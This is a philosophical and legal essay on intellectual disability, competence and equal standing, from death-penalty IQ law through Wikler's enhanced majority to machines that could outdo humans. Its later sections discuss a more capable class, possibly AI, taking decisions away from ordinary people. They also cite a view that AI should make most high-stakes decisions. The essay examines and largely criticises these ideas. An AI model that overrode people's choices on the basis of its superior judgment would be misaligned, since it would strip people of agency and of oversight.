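Texas had already executed Edward Busby, another prisoner with a disability claim, in May, after the Supreme Court lifted a federal appeals court's stay. But *SCOTUS denies intellectual disability claim for Texas death row inmate* (Runnels, 2026) also reports that 20 men with such claims have left the state's death row since 2017, the year of the first *Moore* decision.

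*Atkins*, *Hall* and *Moore* all remain in force. It is now up to the states to decide how to combine several scores, according to *Intellectual disability geography and a life or death decision*, a July 2026 commentary from Harvard's Petrie-Flom Center. In 2016 an Alabama appeals court held that no single piece of evidence is conclusive, but in 2025 it applied a cutoff of 70 and rejected the claim of a man who had scored 72. The Congressional Research Service notes that Congress could protect more people from the federal death penalty than the Constitution requires, for example by setting limits for particular IQ scores.

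## Wikler's enhanced majority: whether a more intelligent class could take away rights

People of ordinary or high intelligence wrote the capacity laws and clinical definitions, and few of them ever expected to fall below the standards they set. The philosopher Daniel Wikler asked whether they would still accept such standards if people far more intelligent than themselves set them. He raised the problem in a 1979 paper on paternalism (restricting people for their own good) and returned to it thirty years later in a chapter on cognitive enhancement, the use of drugs, genetic changes or other technology to raise the mental abilities of healthy people.

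### The puzzle about gifted people

Most people accept that a guardian or a court may sometimes decide for an adult with a mild intellectual disability. If they defend this by pointing to the difference in ability, they run into trouble:

1. People of normal intelligence are better at running their lives than people with mild intellectual disabilities.
2. This difference gives people of normal intelligence the right to restrict people with mild intellectual disabilities for their own good.
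3. Gifted people are better at running their lives than people of normal intelligence.
4. Gifted people therefore have the right to restrict people of normal intelligence for their own good.

Hardly anyone accepts the conclusion. It follows from the relative view of competence, on which a person's right to decide depends on how their ability compares with other people's. Wikler avoided it by rejecting step 2. According to *Coercive paternalism and the intelligence continuum* (Cofnas, 2020), Wikler agreed that intelligence varies continuously but argued that any given task needs only a certain minimum. A mathematician and a bus driver can both check their change in a shop, and the mathematician's extra ability does not make her more qualified to do it. Wikler thought that people of normal intelligence could perform all the tasks that life in modern society requires, so they are all competent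 to run their own lives, and the gifted have no more right to take over than anyone else.

This is the threshold view of competence, and it resembles the test in the Mental Capacity Act, which does not involve comparing a patient with his surgeon. The legal philosopher Joel Feinberg adopted Wikler's argument in 1986. Cofnas rejects it because he thinks errors of reasoning become more common as intelligence falls, even within the normal range. But someone who errs more often than her neighbour may still reason well enough to decide for herself, which is all the threshold view requires.

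### Who decides how hard life is

The minimum ability a person needs depends on the task. A man who pays a neighbour cash every Friday for a room has less to understand than one who signs a thirty-page lease with a deposit scheme and a break clause. If landlords start requiring such leases, the first man may no longer be able to rent a room by himself, even though his abilities have not changed.

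Wikler built his 2009 chapter on this point. *Future Incompetence*, a blog post by the economist Robin Hanson, quotes it at length. Wikler wrote that people with mild or even moderate intellectual disabilities often do not seem dull to themselves on certain farms, but do as soon as they move to the city. He blamed the majority around them: "as that majority arranges society to suit themselves, their less-bright peers become incompetent". The majority then takes away their rights in order to protect them from surroundings that have become dangerous.

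Wikler next imagined that enhancement had made many people, but not everyone, far more intelligent. As Bostrom and Savulescu (2008) summarize the case in *Human Enhancement Ethics*, the enhanced people are as far above a person of normal intelligence as that person is above someone whom the law now treats as incompetent. Wikler asked whether the enhanced would be entitled to take away everyone else's rights, presumably with humane intentions, and answered, "In a word: yes." Bostrom and Savulescu call this a "tentative yes" and add that, in some circumstances, the enhanced might have a duty to act.

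His argument no longer needs the relative view. Continuing the numbering, it runs roughly as follows:

5. A society may restrict people who cannot manage its ordinary affairs, for their own good.
6. Whether people can manage those affairs depends on how demanding the affairs are, as well as on the people.
7. The majority may arrange ordinary affairs to suit itself.
8. An enhanced majority would arrange them in a way that people of normal intelligence could not manage.
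9. An enhanced majority could therefore restrict people of normal intelligence for their own good.

The threshold view resolves the first puzzle but leaves this one, because the enhanced majority also uses a threshold, just a higher one. The argument would also work if machines replaced the enhanced humans.

### A town of 100,000 adults

Suppose a town has 100,000 adults whose IQ scores follow the usual bell curve, and that a person's score alone determines whether they can handle ordinary affairs such as leases, taxes and bank accounts. If handling these affairs requires a score of at least 70, about 2,300 adults can't do it. Redesigning them to require at least 130 would raise that number to about 97,700.

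No majority would take away its own rights, so Wikler's argument depends on enhancement. Suppose 80,000 of the adults raise their scores by 60 points on the existing scale, to an average of 160. Existing tests cannot measure scores that high with any confidence, but 130 would be two standard deviations below the enhanced group's average, as 70 was below the original average.

| Score needed for ordinary affairs | Unenhanced adults who fail | Enhanced adults who fail |
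|---|---|---|
| 70 | 2.3% | Almost none |
| 100 | 50% | Almost none |
| 115 | 84% | 0.1% |
| 130 | 98% | 2.3% |

At a demand of 130, the town's ordinary affairs are about as hard for the enhanced adults as ours are for us. The enhanced adults could therefore arrive at this design through a series of convenient reforms, without ill will and perhaps without noticing. Roughly 19,500 of the 20,000 unenhanced adults could then no longer cope, and neither could about 1,800 of the enhanced.

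The clinical definition of intellectual disability would not protect the unenhanced. If a test publisher drew its new standardisation sample only from the enhanced, a woman who used to score 100 would score 40, and everyone who used to score below 130 would score below 70. She would also have trouble with the demands of daily life, and both her low score and this difficulty would date from childhood, so she would meet all three parts of the diagnosis. Under a statute like New York's Article 17-A, she could then lose the right to make any of her own decisions.

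The blood-test study by Wong and colleagues showed that people's ability to make real decisions doesn't follow their scores this neatly. An enhanced official who assumed that everyone with a low score was incompetent would be wrong about many unenhanced people.

### Does liberalism protect people of normal intelligence?

Classical liberals such as John Stuart Mill hold that nobody may coerce a competent adult except to prevent harm to others. They allow paternalism towards people who are not competent. On this view, people of normal intelligence may restrict some people with severe impairments, but enhanced people may not restrict people of normal intelligence, who are competent.

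This fully answers the first puzzle. Step 2 turns a difference in ability into a right to rule, and a liberal denies that any such difference gives one competent adult authority over another. The answer is much weaker against the later argument, because Wikler's enhanced majority claims that the unenhanced are no longer competent in the society it has built, not that it has a right to restrict competent people. Liberals who define competence as the ability to manage ordinary affairs would have to agree that the unenhanced are no longer competent.

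They could instead attack step 6 and argue that competence does not depend on how demanding a society is. Feinberg's account helps them, since he described the relevant task as people living "their own lives according to their own values". A woman in the redesigned town may be unable to follow the pension rules but still know that she would rather be poor near her sister than rich elsewhere.

Den Hartogh (2015), in *Do we need a threshold conception of competence?*, argues that if control over one's own life is all that counts, people need only be able to tell their options apart and choose between them. Nearly every unenhanced adult could do that, but so could many people with intellectual disabilities or dementia whom courts now find incapable. Liberals can use this reply against the enhanced only if they are willing to let those people make their own decisions again, which would bring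 liberals close to the position of the UN disability committee. They can't consistently judge their own competence by personal values while requiring other people to understand a lease.

### Who may choose how a society works

There is a serious case for step 7, which lets the majority arrange things to suit itself, even though it may look like the weakest part of the argument. The philosopher Allen Buchanan has argued that governments should treat biomedical enhancement as a legitimate activity. In a response, *The Harms of Enhancement and the Conclusive Reasons View*, Douglas (2015) lists ways one person's enhancement could harm others. One is that it could become permissible to treat them in ways that would have been wrong before.

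His example is political. Most people think they have the right to run a democracy, although some adults with cognitive disabilities can't understand its institutions and children may not vote in it. If they are right, people capable of much more sophisticated coordination might have the right to introduce institutions that would shut ordinary people out. Douglas presents this only as something one might think. But anyone who rejects it has to explain why people of normal intelligence may choose a scheme of cooperation too complex for others, while enhanced people may not.

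The enhanced could also point to the benefits of enhancement. Douglas reports Buchanan's view that enhancement would make people more productive and that the unenhanced would share in the gains through lower prices, faster science, and better responses to pandemics and climate change. A society that kept every institution simple enough for a person with an IQ of 70 might have to give up some of these benefits.

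Even if the enhanced may choose a more complex scheme, that does not give them the right to make other people's personal decisions. Very few people could help run a central bank, but nobody appoints guardians for the rest of us because of that. A man who cannot follow the enhanced legislature's debates can still decide whether to marry. Wikler can argue from this man's exclusion to guardianship only if step 5 also holds and the complexity extends to the man's own affairs.

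Political exclusion would still be dangerous in itself. People who have lost any effective say in lawmaking cannot vote against a law that takes away their other rights. Those rights would then depend heavily on the intentions of the people in charge, and greater intelligence does not guarantee good intentions. Douglas notes that enhanced people might become so different from others that they could no longer empathise with them. In *Enhancement and Civic Virtue*, Jefferson, Douglas and colleagues mostly expect enhancement to improve political life, but they also consider the worry that unequal access could create a politically skilled elite that serves its own interests.

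### What designers owe the people they exclude

One can also challenge step 7 by accepting that the majority may design society but arguing that it must accommodate the people its design would exclude. In the invented town, the enhanced could keep their elaborate leases but would also have to offer a one-page version.

Wikler anticipated something like this. He wrote that humane governments try to preserve as much free choice as they can, but that nobody assumes a natural right against every arrangement that puts less talented people at a disadvantage. He is correct that such a right would be too strong, since it would let one person who cannot read veto all written contracts. But the majority may still have to justify each arrangement that excludes people, and to choose a less exclusionary one where the burden of doing so is small.

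*Autonomy, Competence and Non-interference*, which discusses how much competence the law should require for risky decisions, supports such a burden. It argues that rights against interference are vital to carrying out our plans, so any measure that makes them harder to acquire needs a justification. Redesigning leases so that only people with an IQ of 130 or higher can sign them is such a measure, whatever the designers intended.

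In many cases the enhanced could accommodate others with very little effort. Most adults can use a bank card, although almost none know how banks settle payments with one another, because they do not have to handle the settlement themselves. The coloured bars that Bailey and colleagues designed made financial choices easier to weigh. An enhanced majority would presumably be better than we are at inventing such aids, so it would have less excuse than we do for leaving people out.

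Accommodation has limits, though. Simplifying some choices may remove essential information, and in an emergency people could die because a simpler procedure took longer. The reply therefore defeats step 7 as a general permission but allows particular exceptions. The enhanced might be entitled to keep an unenhanced man out of a market that nobody could explain to him, but that wouldn't justify supervising the rest of his life.

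People of normal intelligence would have the same duty now. Wikler asked whether we really have grounds to be suspicious of self-appointed guardians, "Or do the shoes just hurt because they would be on our feet?" Anyone who would expect enhanced people to offer a one-page lease has reason to offer one to the man with an IQ of 55 who wants to rent a flat. The Mental Capacity Act entitles him to a simple explanation of the lease, but it does not require the lease itself to be simplified.

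### Weighing instead of a threshold

Den Hartogh mainly argues against the idea behind step 5, that people lose their authority to decide if their ability falls below some level and otherwise keep it. He argues that decision-making abilities come in degrees, and that we cannot tell from facts about a person's mind how much ability is enough. When a doctor calls a patient "competent", she combines an observation about the patient with a judgement about whose decision should stand. Doctors who require more ability for riskier decisions are already taking possible harm into account, but they present the result as a finding about the patient's abilities.

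He would rather have them openly weigh considerations such as the person's decision-making ability, the risk of harm, how much the decision matters to the person's own values, and how intrusive interference would be. For example, a law that makes moped riders wear helmets is a small burden on them, while forced medication or confinement in an institution is a severe one.

Suppose a 40-year-old nurse with an IQ of 100 lives in the redesigned town. She wants to put her savings into a fund whose terms she cannot follow, and her enhanced advisers can see that it will almost certainly collapse. She is poorly able to judge the fund, the loss would be severe, and her choice of fund doesn't reflect anything she cares about. Making her wait a month before investing would be a small intrusion. The town could probably require the wait under den Hartogh's approach.

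She also has a gangrenous foot and, like C in the English case, refuses an amputation, understanding that she may die. The decision concerns her own body and how she wants to live, and operating on her by force would be an extreme intrusion. These considerations outweigh the possible harm, even though it is greater than in the case of the savings.

Step 5 therefore fails as a rule about whole classes of people. Even if the nurse cannot manage most of the town's ordinary affairs, the enhanced would have to justify each restriction separately. But den Hartogh's view also protects her less than the threshold view, on which nobody may overrule her for her own good once she is competent to make a decision. On den Hartogh's view, her refusal of the amputation can be overruled if the balance of reasons is against it. If enhanced doctors could predict harm far more accurately than ours, they could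 justify overruling more refusals.

Wikler sees part of the danger himself. He writes that the strongest argument for a test based on ability alone, at least in law, is that people are so fallible about what is really good for someone else. An enhanced majority might be less fallible, which would weaken the argument when the unenhanced needed it most. Officials may also have aims other than the person's good. When Virginia's officials sterilised Carrie Buck, they were thinking mainly of public expense. A fixed legal threshold gives some protection against such officials because they cannot weigh their own purposes when applying it.

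Den Hartogh also gives a reason to hold back that applies even when no one makes a mistake. When carers stop a woman with dementia from cooking or spending her money, they may be able to justify it, but not to her. She feels they no longer treat her as an equal. The nurse would be in the same position if the enhanced could not explain their reasons in terms she could follow, and this would happen more often as the gap in intelligence widened.

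### Two rights inside competence

Bromwich and Millum argue in *The Separate Grounds of Competence* (2026) that competence combines two rights that philosophers have wrongly treated as one. The first is the power to change what other people may do to you, for example by consenting to surgery or giving away your property. The second is a claim that others should not interfere with your decision for your own good.

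They illustrate the difference with a case from Iowa. Donna Rayhons had severe dementia and lived in a nursing home, where she was visibly happy whenever her husband, Henry, visited. After a doctor there agreed that she could no longer consent to sex, prosecutors charged Henry with sexual abuse. The jury acquitted him because the prosecution could not prove that any sexual activity had taken place.

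Bromwich and Millum base the power to consent on the capacity to value. A person who values a relationship, rather than only wanting it, believes it is worthwhile, tends to have fitting emotions about it, and treats it as a reason to act. Donna's steady affection for Henry suggests that she may still have been able to value their relationship, even though she could not have compared complicated options. If so, her consent could have been valid. But they base the claim against paternalism on the capacity to be responsible for one's actions, including knowingly taking on a risk. That capacity requires much greater cognitive ability. If Donna had lost it, her carers had a duty to consider whether sex with Henry was good for her, even if her consent was valid.

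Their account divides Wikler's conclusion in step 9 into two parts, though it was not written for his puzzle. No redesign of leases or pensions would stop the nurse from valuing her work, her friends or her home. She would keep the power to consent, so the enhanced could not treat her agreement as meaningless, the way adults treat a toddler's offer to give away a toy. Her claim against paternalism is less secure. If she cannot understand what could go wrong with the fund, she cannot knowingly accept the risk, and the enhanced would have some grounds for stepping in on that decision, though not on every choice she makes.

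Bromwich and Millum also object to requiring a higher standard of competence for riskier decisions. They imagine a young woman with a mild cognitive impairment and acute appendicitis. The decision whether to have the operation is very risky but simple, because she is likely to live if she has it and may well die if she doesn't. The decision whether to have an extra X-ray first is much less risky but harder to think through, since she would have to weigh a small chance of correcting the diagnosis against a tiny long-term risk of cancer and a bill. Risk therefore does not make a decision difficult. This is a good objection to treating risk as part of competence, but it does not refute den Hartogh, who agrees that risk and ability are different and wants to weigh both.

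The appendicitis example also exposes a gap in step 6. An enhanced majority could make leases, taxes and pensions as complicated as it liked, because people write the rules for them, but it could not make appendicitis more complicated. Enhanced surgeons might offer twenty new treatments, and the patient might be unable to choose among them, but she could still understand what it means to refuse them all. Wikler's argument is strongest for dealings with institutions and weakest for decisions about bodies and close relationships, which people would least want to lose the right to make.

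Courts could still make even those decisions harder by requiring a person to know more. In England today, the standard stays low because, under *JB*, people with impairments need not foresee more than people with full capacity. In a town where most people with full capacity were enhanced, they would foresee far more, and the same rule would allow judges to ask far more of the nurse. To protect her, judges would have to require only that she understand the few facts that matter to the decision, such as that she may die without the operation, regardless of how much her neighbours could foresee.

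## Equal standing among people of unequal intelligence

If the enhanced officials in Wikler's town could justify taking some financial decisions away from the nurse, she would lose part of her legal agency. She would keep her legal standing, so her house would still belong to her, and nobody could sell her or experiment on her.

On 25 February 1809, a week before leaving office as U.S. president, Thomas Jefferson wrote that intelligence gives nobody higher standing than anyone else. He was thanking Henri Grégoire, a French bishop who opposed slavery, for a book on the literature of Black people. In the letter, published as *Extract from Thomas Jefferson to Henri Grégoire*, he observed that Isaac Newton's superior understanding had not made him "Lord of the person or property of others".

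### Jefferson's rule and his conduct

Jefferson published doubts about the natural intelligence of Black people in the 1780s. He later told Grégoire that he hoped to see them refuted, and admitted that he had formed them in Virginia, where Black people had little chance to develop or use their abilities. But "whatever be their degree of talent," he wrote, "it is no measure of their rights." Under this rule, even if one group were less intelligent, that would not justify enslaving it.

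Jefferson did not consistently hold that talent is no measure of rights. At the end of his *Letter to Henri Gregoire*, he thanked Grégoire for examples of "respectable intelligence" that would hasten "the day of their relief". If rights do not depend on talent, nobody should have to wait for such examples. Perhaps he meant only that they would change white people's minds. Eight months later, in his *Letter from Thomas Jefferson to Joel Barlow (October 8, 1809)*, he dismissed the bishop's evidence as credulously collected and described his own reply as "a very soft answer". He also belittled Benjamin Banneker, a Black astronomer who calculated almanacs, as having "a mind of very common stature indeed".

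Jefferson enslaved more than 600 people over his life, according to Monticello's *Thomas Jefferson's Attitudes Toward Slavery*, a page by the museum at his former plantation. He freed ten, all from one family, and gave 85 to relatives, the museum reports in *How many people did Thomas Jefferson own?*

In 1814 Edward Coles, a younger Virginian, told Thomas Jefferson that he planned to free the people he enslaved. In his reply, the *Letter from Thomas Jefferson to Edward Coles (August 25, 1814)*, Jefferson urged him not to. He argued that people brought up in slavery, with no need to think ahead, became "as incapable as children of taking care of themselves", and that owners should feed, clothe and protect them until a general emancipation.

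That argument does not contradict the sentence about Newton, because it is about competence, not rank. It resembles the argument of Wikler's enhanced majority, since slaveholders had created the conditions they then cited as a reason for keeping control. Even if Jefferson had been right about the incapacity, it could have justified at most appointing a guardian. A guardian has duties to a child and cannot give the child away as part of a dowry, as Jefferson did with some of the people he enslaved.

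### Equally inside the circle

Jefferson did not explain why his rule is true. People differ in intelligence and in almost every other ability, so what do they have equally that could give them equal rights?

John Rawls (1999), in *A Theory of Justice*, answered with the idea of a range property, which everything within a range has equally, despite differences in the features that place it there. His example was being inside a circle. If a circle has radius 1 and its centre is where two axes cross, a point (*x*, *y*) is inside when *x*² + *y*² is less than 1. The sum is 0.01 for (0.1, 0) and 0.90 for (0.9, 0.3), so both points are inside. The first is closer to the centre, but neither is more inside the circle than the other.

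Rawls held that everyone with a minimum capacity for moral personality is owed the same basic liberties. A person with this capacity can have a conception of their own good, expressed in a plan of life, and a sense of justice, which is a normally effective desire to act on fair principles. Someone with an exceptional sense of justice may make a better judge and deserve whatever benefits go with the job, but gets no additional basic rights.

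Rawls thought this minimum was not at all demanding and that only scattered individuals, not any race or recognised group, lacked it. It is also not a test score. D.D., the Brooklyn busboy with an IQ of 54, was saving for an engagement ring, so he had a plan for his life.

Unlike the circle, which has an edge on every side, Rawls's range has a lower limit but no upper one. A being far abler than Newton would still be within that range and have the same basic rights as D.D.

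### Why should the minimum matter more than the differences above it?

The point (1, 0.1) is just outside the circle, because the squares of its coordinates sum to 1.01. The point (0.9, 0.3) is only about 0.22 away but is inside the circle, about 0.95 from the centre. Why should these two nearby points be treated differently when two distant points are treated alike?

*The Problem of Basic Equality* (Kirby, 2024) sets out the same difficulty for people. If rationality gives people moral worth, more of it would seem to give more worth, since rationality comes in degrees. The philosopher Richard Arneson calls this a "pressure of reason" towards the conclusion that people are unequal. Anyone can define a range of rationality and observe that everyone in it is equally in it, but the same would be true of a range that began at Newton's level.

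Rawls thought the difficulty seems serious only because people assume justice must maximise something. If the aim is the greatest total satisfaction, people's productivity and capacity for enjoyment matter, and giving some people fewer rights might raise the total. Rawls's own theory is about fair terms of cooperation rather than maximising a total, and he concluded that "those who can give justice are owed justice."

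A lease works the same way. Newton would have understood a lease better than his neighbour, but if both understood enough to sign one, Newton would not have been more of a tenant. A minimum standard makes sense because a lease requires only that each party can keep its terms. This is a good answer for anyone who agrees that standing is about living together on fair terms, but it will not persuade someone who thinks that standing reflects how valuable a being is. Rawls conceded that his account of equality was not strictly an argument.

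Kirby distinguishes a range property from what he calls a bare property. Being longer than ten metres is a range property because someone has to choose the ten metres, while having a length at all is a bare property and requires no such choice. But he argues that with either kind, we still have to explain why being within the range, or merely having the property, should count when the degree does not.

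He suggests looking instead at how people stand in relation to one another, and revives an argument by Herbert Spiegelberg, who wrote in the 1940s that nobody deserves the advantages they are born with. Newton did not earn his brain, so it is hard to see how it could entitle him to rule others. The argument is appealing, but a chimpanzee did not earn its brain either, so some other criterion must determine which beings the argument covers.

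### Carter's reply: respect means not measuring

The political philosopher Ian Carter defends range properties with an account of respect. He argues that once people pass a minimum level of ability, respecting them as agents means not looking inside them to grade their abilities. He calls this opacity respect because it treats the person as opaque.

Giving Newton more respect because he reasons better would require measuring how well he and his neighbours reason. Carter does not deny that they differ, but he thinks that measuring them for this purpose is itself disrespectful. *Basic Equality Revisited* (Carter, 2021) argues that societies construct a person's moral or political status, and that they should base it on whether the person's abilities fall within a certain range, not on where in that range they fall.

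An obvious problem for Carter's view is that states measure people all the time. Schools mark exams, and licensing offices test drivers. Some of this is easy to reconcile with the view, since a man who fails his driving test can't drive but is not a lesser citizen. *Opacity Respect, Bureaucracy and Philanthropy* (Carter 2019) replies to Christopher Nathan's worry that the theory would rule out many everyday judgements of ability. In one version of the theory, individuals must not grade each other's basic capacities as agents, so a restaurant could judge whether a cook can cook, but not whether he is fully a person. The state must also avoid grading certain less basic capacities.

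Assessments of mental capacity are harder to reconcile with Carter's theory, because someone has to assess a person's abilities to find out whether they meet the minimum. The Mental Capacity Act limits this in two ways that fit the theory well. Doctors must presume that a patient has capacity, so they have no reason to assess it until they have a reason to doubt it. And patients who pass easily gain nothing over those who barely pass.

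But the woman in *Re E* was a former medical student, well above any general minimum for being an agent, and a judge still examined her reasoning about food in detail. Carter could answer that every decision has its own minimum, and that opacity begins only when a person has passed it. This would leave people little protection, because the state could examine their capacities again for each new decision. A better answer is that a capacity assessment always denies a person some respect, even when they pass, so the assessor needs a good reason to begin one. This makes the UN disability committee's complaint about unequal testing easy to understand, because people with a diagnosis lose respect in this way much more often than others.

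### Humans below the minimum and animals above it

In *Animal Liberation* (1975), Peter Singer quoted Jefferson's letter to Grégoire and extended its reasoning to animals. If greater intelligence does not entitle one human to use another, he asked, how can it entitle humans to use animals? Singer bases equality on the capacity to suffer, which is a bare property in Kirby's sense. Any being that can suffer has interests, and similar interests deserve equal consideration whoever has them. He thinks that killing a being that is aware of itself as having a future is usually worse than killing one that is not, so he did not conclude that every life is equally valuable.

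Most people want to say that all humans have a higher status than all animals. Jeff McMahan often asks his students why it would be worse to kill one of them than a squirrel. He reports in *Radical Cognitive Limitation* that they always mention abilities such as planning, language, and telling right from wrong. He cannot recall any student answering that it would be worse because students are human or have an immortal soul.

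McMahan thinks the students are right that our higher status comes from our higher psychological capacities. But this view has a problem with the humans he calls radically cognitively limited, whose capacities and potential are no greater than a chimpanzee's, in some cases from birth. If they share our status, it must be for some other reason. If capacities are the only reason, either these humans have a lower status than other people or some animals have a higher one than we usually suppose.

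McMahan's argument applies to far fewer people than it may seem to. In an earlier article, *Cognitive Disability, Misfortune, and Justice*, he described people who lack self-consciousness and are almost entirely unresponsive to others, and wrote that none of his claims applied to mild or moderate impairment. AB, whose recorded IQ was 48, had a boyfriend and held opinions about measles. McMahan's claims about chimpanzees do not apply to him or to the tenant with an IQ of 55.

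The philosopher Eva Kittay, whose daughter Sesha has severe cognitive disabilities, rejects the comparison with animals. As McMahan quotes her, she does not know what it means for a human to have an animal's cognition, and she doubts that anyone could identify such a person with certainty. She points out that some people with severe impairments plainly appreciate music.

McMahan replies that every human brain develops gradually. A newly conscious fetus is less capable than an adult chimpanzee in every respect that seems to matter, while a child a few years old is more capable. A human being whose brain permanently stopped developing at seven months of pregnancy would remain less capable than the chimpanzee. He allows that someone who can appreciate music may fall outside his category if no animal can do the same, but he asks why that ability should affect moral status.

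He is probably right that such humans can exist. Kittay's doubt about identifying them still matters for the law, because officials would have to decide who they were. Virginia's witnesses misjudged Carrie Buck's baby, who later made her school's honour roll. The same mistake in a decision about legal standing could cause much more harm than a sterilisation order.

In Kittay's positive account, a mother owes her daughter care because the girl is her daughter, whatever the girl's abilities. Kittay thinks that being human is a relationship of this sort, and that other people must recognise each person as some mother's child. But a bond between two people gives reasons mainly to those two, and it is less clear why a stranger to Sesha should have the same reasons. Racists have also appealed to kinship to justify favouring their own group.

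Perhaps people should stop looking for a basis for equality. Phillips (2024), in *When equality needs no justification*, warns that the language of moral equality encourages the grading of people that it is meant to prevent. The warning fits the discussion of Newton's rights, which led to a comparison between disabled people and chimpanzees. But a society that refuses to give a reason for treating humans as equals can do little to persuade someone who does not already agree.

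Rawls left open whether moral personality was necessary for equal justice, but he thought it would be unwise to withhold justice from anyone who lacked it, because of the risk to just institutions. He included infants because they have the potential to develop moral personality, but admitted that people permanently without it "may present a difficulty". He thought people owed animals compassion but not strict justice.

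### Could anyone have a higher status than a person?

McMahan's students rank themselves above squirrels because human mental lives are much richer. A being whose mental life was that much richer than a human's could use the same reasoning to rank itself above the students.

Higher moral status would affect who may be killed to save others, as well as how people are treated at work. Many people think it permissible to kill a mouse in an experiment that may save human lives, but hardly anyone thinks it permissible to kill a healthy farmhand to give his organs to five dying people as intelligent as Newton. If beings existed whose status was as far above ours as ours is above a mouse's, they might be entitled to take the farmhand's organs.

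Allen Buchanan, the defender of enhancement to whom Douglas was responding, argued in 2009 that enhancement would not create beings with a higher moral status than persons. In his view, personhood is a threshold. Any being that can act on reasons and answer to others for what it does is a person, and all persons have the same moral status. A being that reasoned a thousand times better would be a more impressive person, but it would have no more right over the farmhand's life than Newton had. Buchanan was more worried that enhanced people would wrongly treat others as inferiors.

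Nicholas Agar replied that we have no reason to think persons have the highest possible moral status. Stones have none, animals that can feel have some, and persons have more, so there may well be a status above ours. He accepted that we cannot describe the ability that would mark it, but pointed out that a mouse cannot form the idea of a person either. He concluded that it would be wrong to create beings with that status, because they might be justified in sacrificing ordinary people for their own needs.

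Agar's ladder is a weak basis for a prediction. It has only three steps, and each move up involves a new kind of ability. Mice, unlike stones, can feel, and persons, unlike mice, owe each other reasons. Better reasoning would improve an ability that persons already have, so it would not by itself be a fourth step. Still, Buchanan cannot rule out a new kind of ability merely because no one has described it.

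Douglas also thinks that enhancement might produce beings of higher status, and in earlier work he argued that Buchanan had not shown otherwise. But he has suggested that the overall distribution of protection might be no worse, since the new beings would gain protection that ordinary people lost. That may be true of the total, but the farmhand would still have less protection than before.

Political exclusion, as in Buchanan's example, does not require the enhanced to have higher status. Adults already keep children from voting without thinking that a child's life matters less, so the unenhanced could lose political power even if Buchanan is right that all persons are equals.

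### What each view would mean for the law

Legislators who based legal standing directly on one of these views would treat people with the most severe impairments, and beings far more capable than us, very differently.

| Basis of standing | Humans with the most severe impairments | Beings far abler than any human |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity to suffer (Singer) | Their interests count as much as anyone's similar interests | Their interests count no more than ours for being theirs |
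| Psychological capacities (McMahan) | Possibly lower standing | Possibly higher standing, unless there is a limit |
| Minimum of personhood (Rawls, Buchanan) | Not settled by the minimum | The same standing as any person |
| Being human (Kittay) | Full standing | No answer unless they are human |
| No known upper limit (Agar) | Not settled | Possibly higher standing |

Legislators can combine approaches. They can treat being human as enough for full standing without claiming that nothing else could be enough. Nobody would then have to pass a test to count as a rights holder, and the law could later recognise beings that are not human. Legislators can also adopt Buchanan's threshold as an upper limit, so that greater ability gives no one extra standing. A court could still find that someone was unable to make a particular decision, as English courts do, but that finding would affect only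 the person's agency.

The philosophical case for the first rule is incomplete, since no one has fully explained why being human matters in itself. The practical case is much stronger, because a person whom officials wrongly judge to fall below a minimum may lose every protection, and those most at risk of this mistake are often the least able to complain.

If Agar is right, a law that recognizes no status above personhood could also be a mistake, because it might deny a higher being something it was entitled to, such as the farmhand's organs. But ordinary people would have no way to check a claim to higher status, and the beings who made it would benefit from it, just as slaveholders profited from their own judgments about the abilities of the people they enslaved.

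## Human legal capacity beside far more intelligent machines

The first beings far more capable than any human may well be machines rather than enhanced people. Long before anyone settled the machines' moral status, courts would have to decide whether a person's signature, refusal or vote still counts when a machine could have chosen better.

As of late 2026, AI systems outperform leading specialists on some well-defined problems in mathematics and software. *Superintelligence and Law* (Kolt, 2026) cites Claude Code, an Anthropic program that does the work of skilled software engineers by itself, and systems that interpret contracts and draft judicial opinions. AI is less dependable on other tasks. The blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2026), in *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, wants AI to eventually make most high-stakes decisions, but concedes that current models hallucinate (present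 false statements as facts) and lack stable preferences.

### Why an IQ score does not measure the gap

According to *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026), anyone who scores an AI system on an IQ test assumes that a system scoring 130 is about as intelligent as a person with the same score. But abilities may be spread quite differently among machines, so a rise from 50 to 55, which is small on the human scale, could be a large improvement in an AI system.

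IQ tests work for people because performance on their tasks correlates with other abilities. Someone who solves hard puzzles can usually also follow a new set of instructions at work. *Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence* (2025) argues that training an AI system breaks these correlations, partly because the system has access to far more practice material and old tests than a person could memorise. *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (2025) makes the related point that equal scores need not mean equal intelligence unless the test has measurement invariance, which means that it measures the same trait in the same way in both people and language models.

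Even a perfect IQ test could not measure how far a machine was ahead of all humans, because IQ scores rank people against other people. If scores followed the bell curve exactly, the highest scorer among 8.2 billion people would get about 195. A machine slightly better than that person and a machine vastly better would both rank above everyone. A legislature that wanted to take rights from people once machines were a certain distance ahead could therefore not use IQ to measure that distance.

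### Three rules as machines improve

A 45-year-old electrician of average intelligence makes his own decisions about his savings, health and home. Under a relative rule, whoever decides best has the right to decide. Under a functional rule, he keeps each decision he can understand, and under the UN disability committee's rule, he keeps them all. No court has applied any of these rules to a machine, so the table is inferred from how the rules work among people.

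| What machines can do | Relative rule | Functional rule | Every adult has capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose investments better than any expert | He loses decisions about investments | He keeps every decision he can understand | He keeps every decision |
| Make every kind of decision better than any human, and explain the options | He loses every decision | He keeps every decision he can understand, perhaps more than before | He keeps every decision |
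| Run arrangements that no human can understand, even after an explanation | He loses every decision | He loses decisions about those arrangements | He keeps every decision, including those he cannot understand |

Under a relative rule, the electrician would have lost the legal capacity to make his own investment decisions before any machine arrived, because human fund managers already know more than he does. Under the functional rule, better machines could increase his capacity. If an AI system explained investments more clearly than any adviser, he might become able to make choices he can't make now, as people did with the help of Bailey's coloured bars.

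The bottom row would be different in England and Wales because the Mental Capacity Act has an impairment requirement. An ordinary human brain is not an impairment, so the electrician would keep the right to choose a fund that nobody understands. A man with a learning disability who understood it at least as well might lose that right. Ireland's statute has no impairment requirement, so on its wording nobody would have the capacity to choose the fund. Critics of the English Act call its impairment requirement discriminatory, but it would become most people's main protection, though only as long as "impairment" meant falling short of other humans.

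### A patient who refuses the recommended treatment

Suppose a 62-year-old woman who has sung in choirs all her life has throat cancer. A medical AI system with a better record than any surgeon recommends removing her larynx. It estimates that she has a 90% chance of surviving five years with the operation and a 60% chance with radiotherapy. She chooses radiotherapy because she wants to keep her voice.

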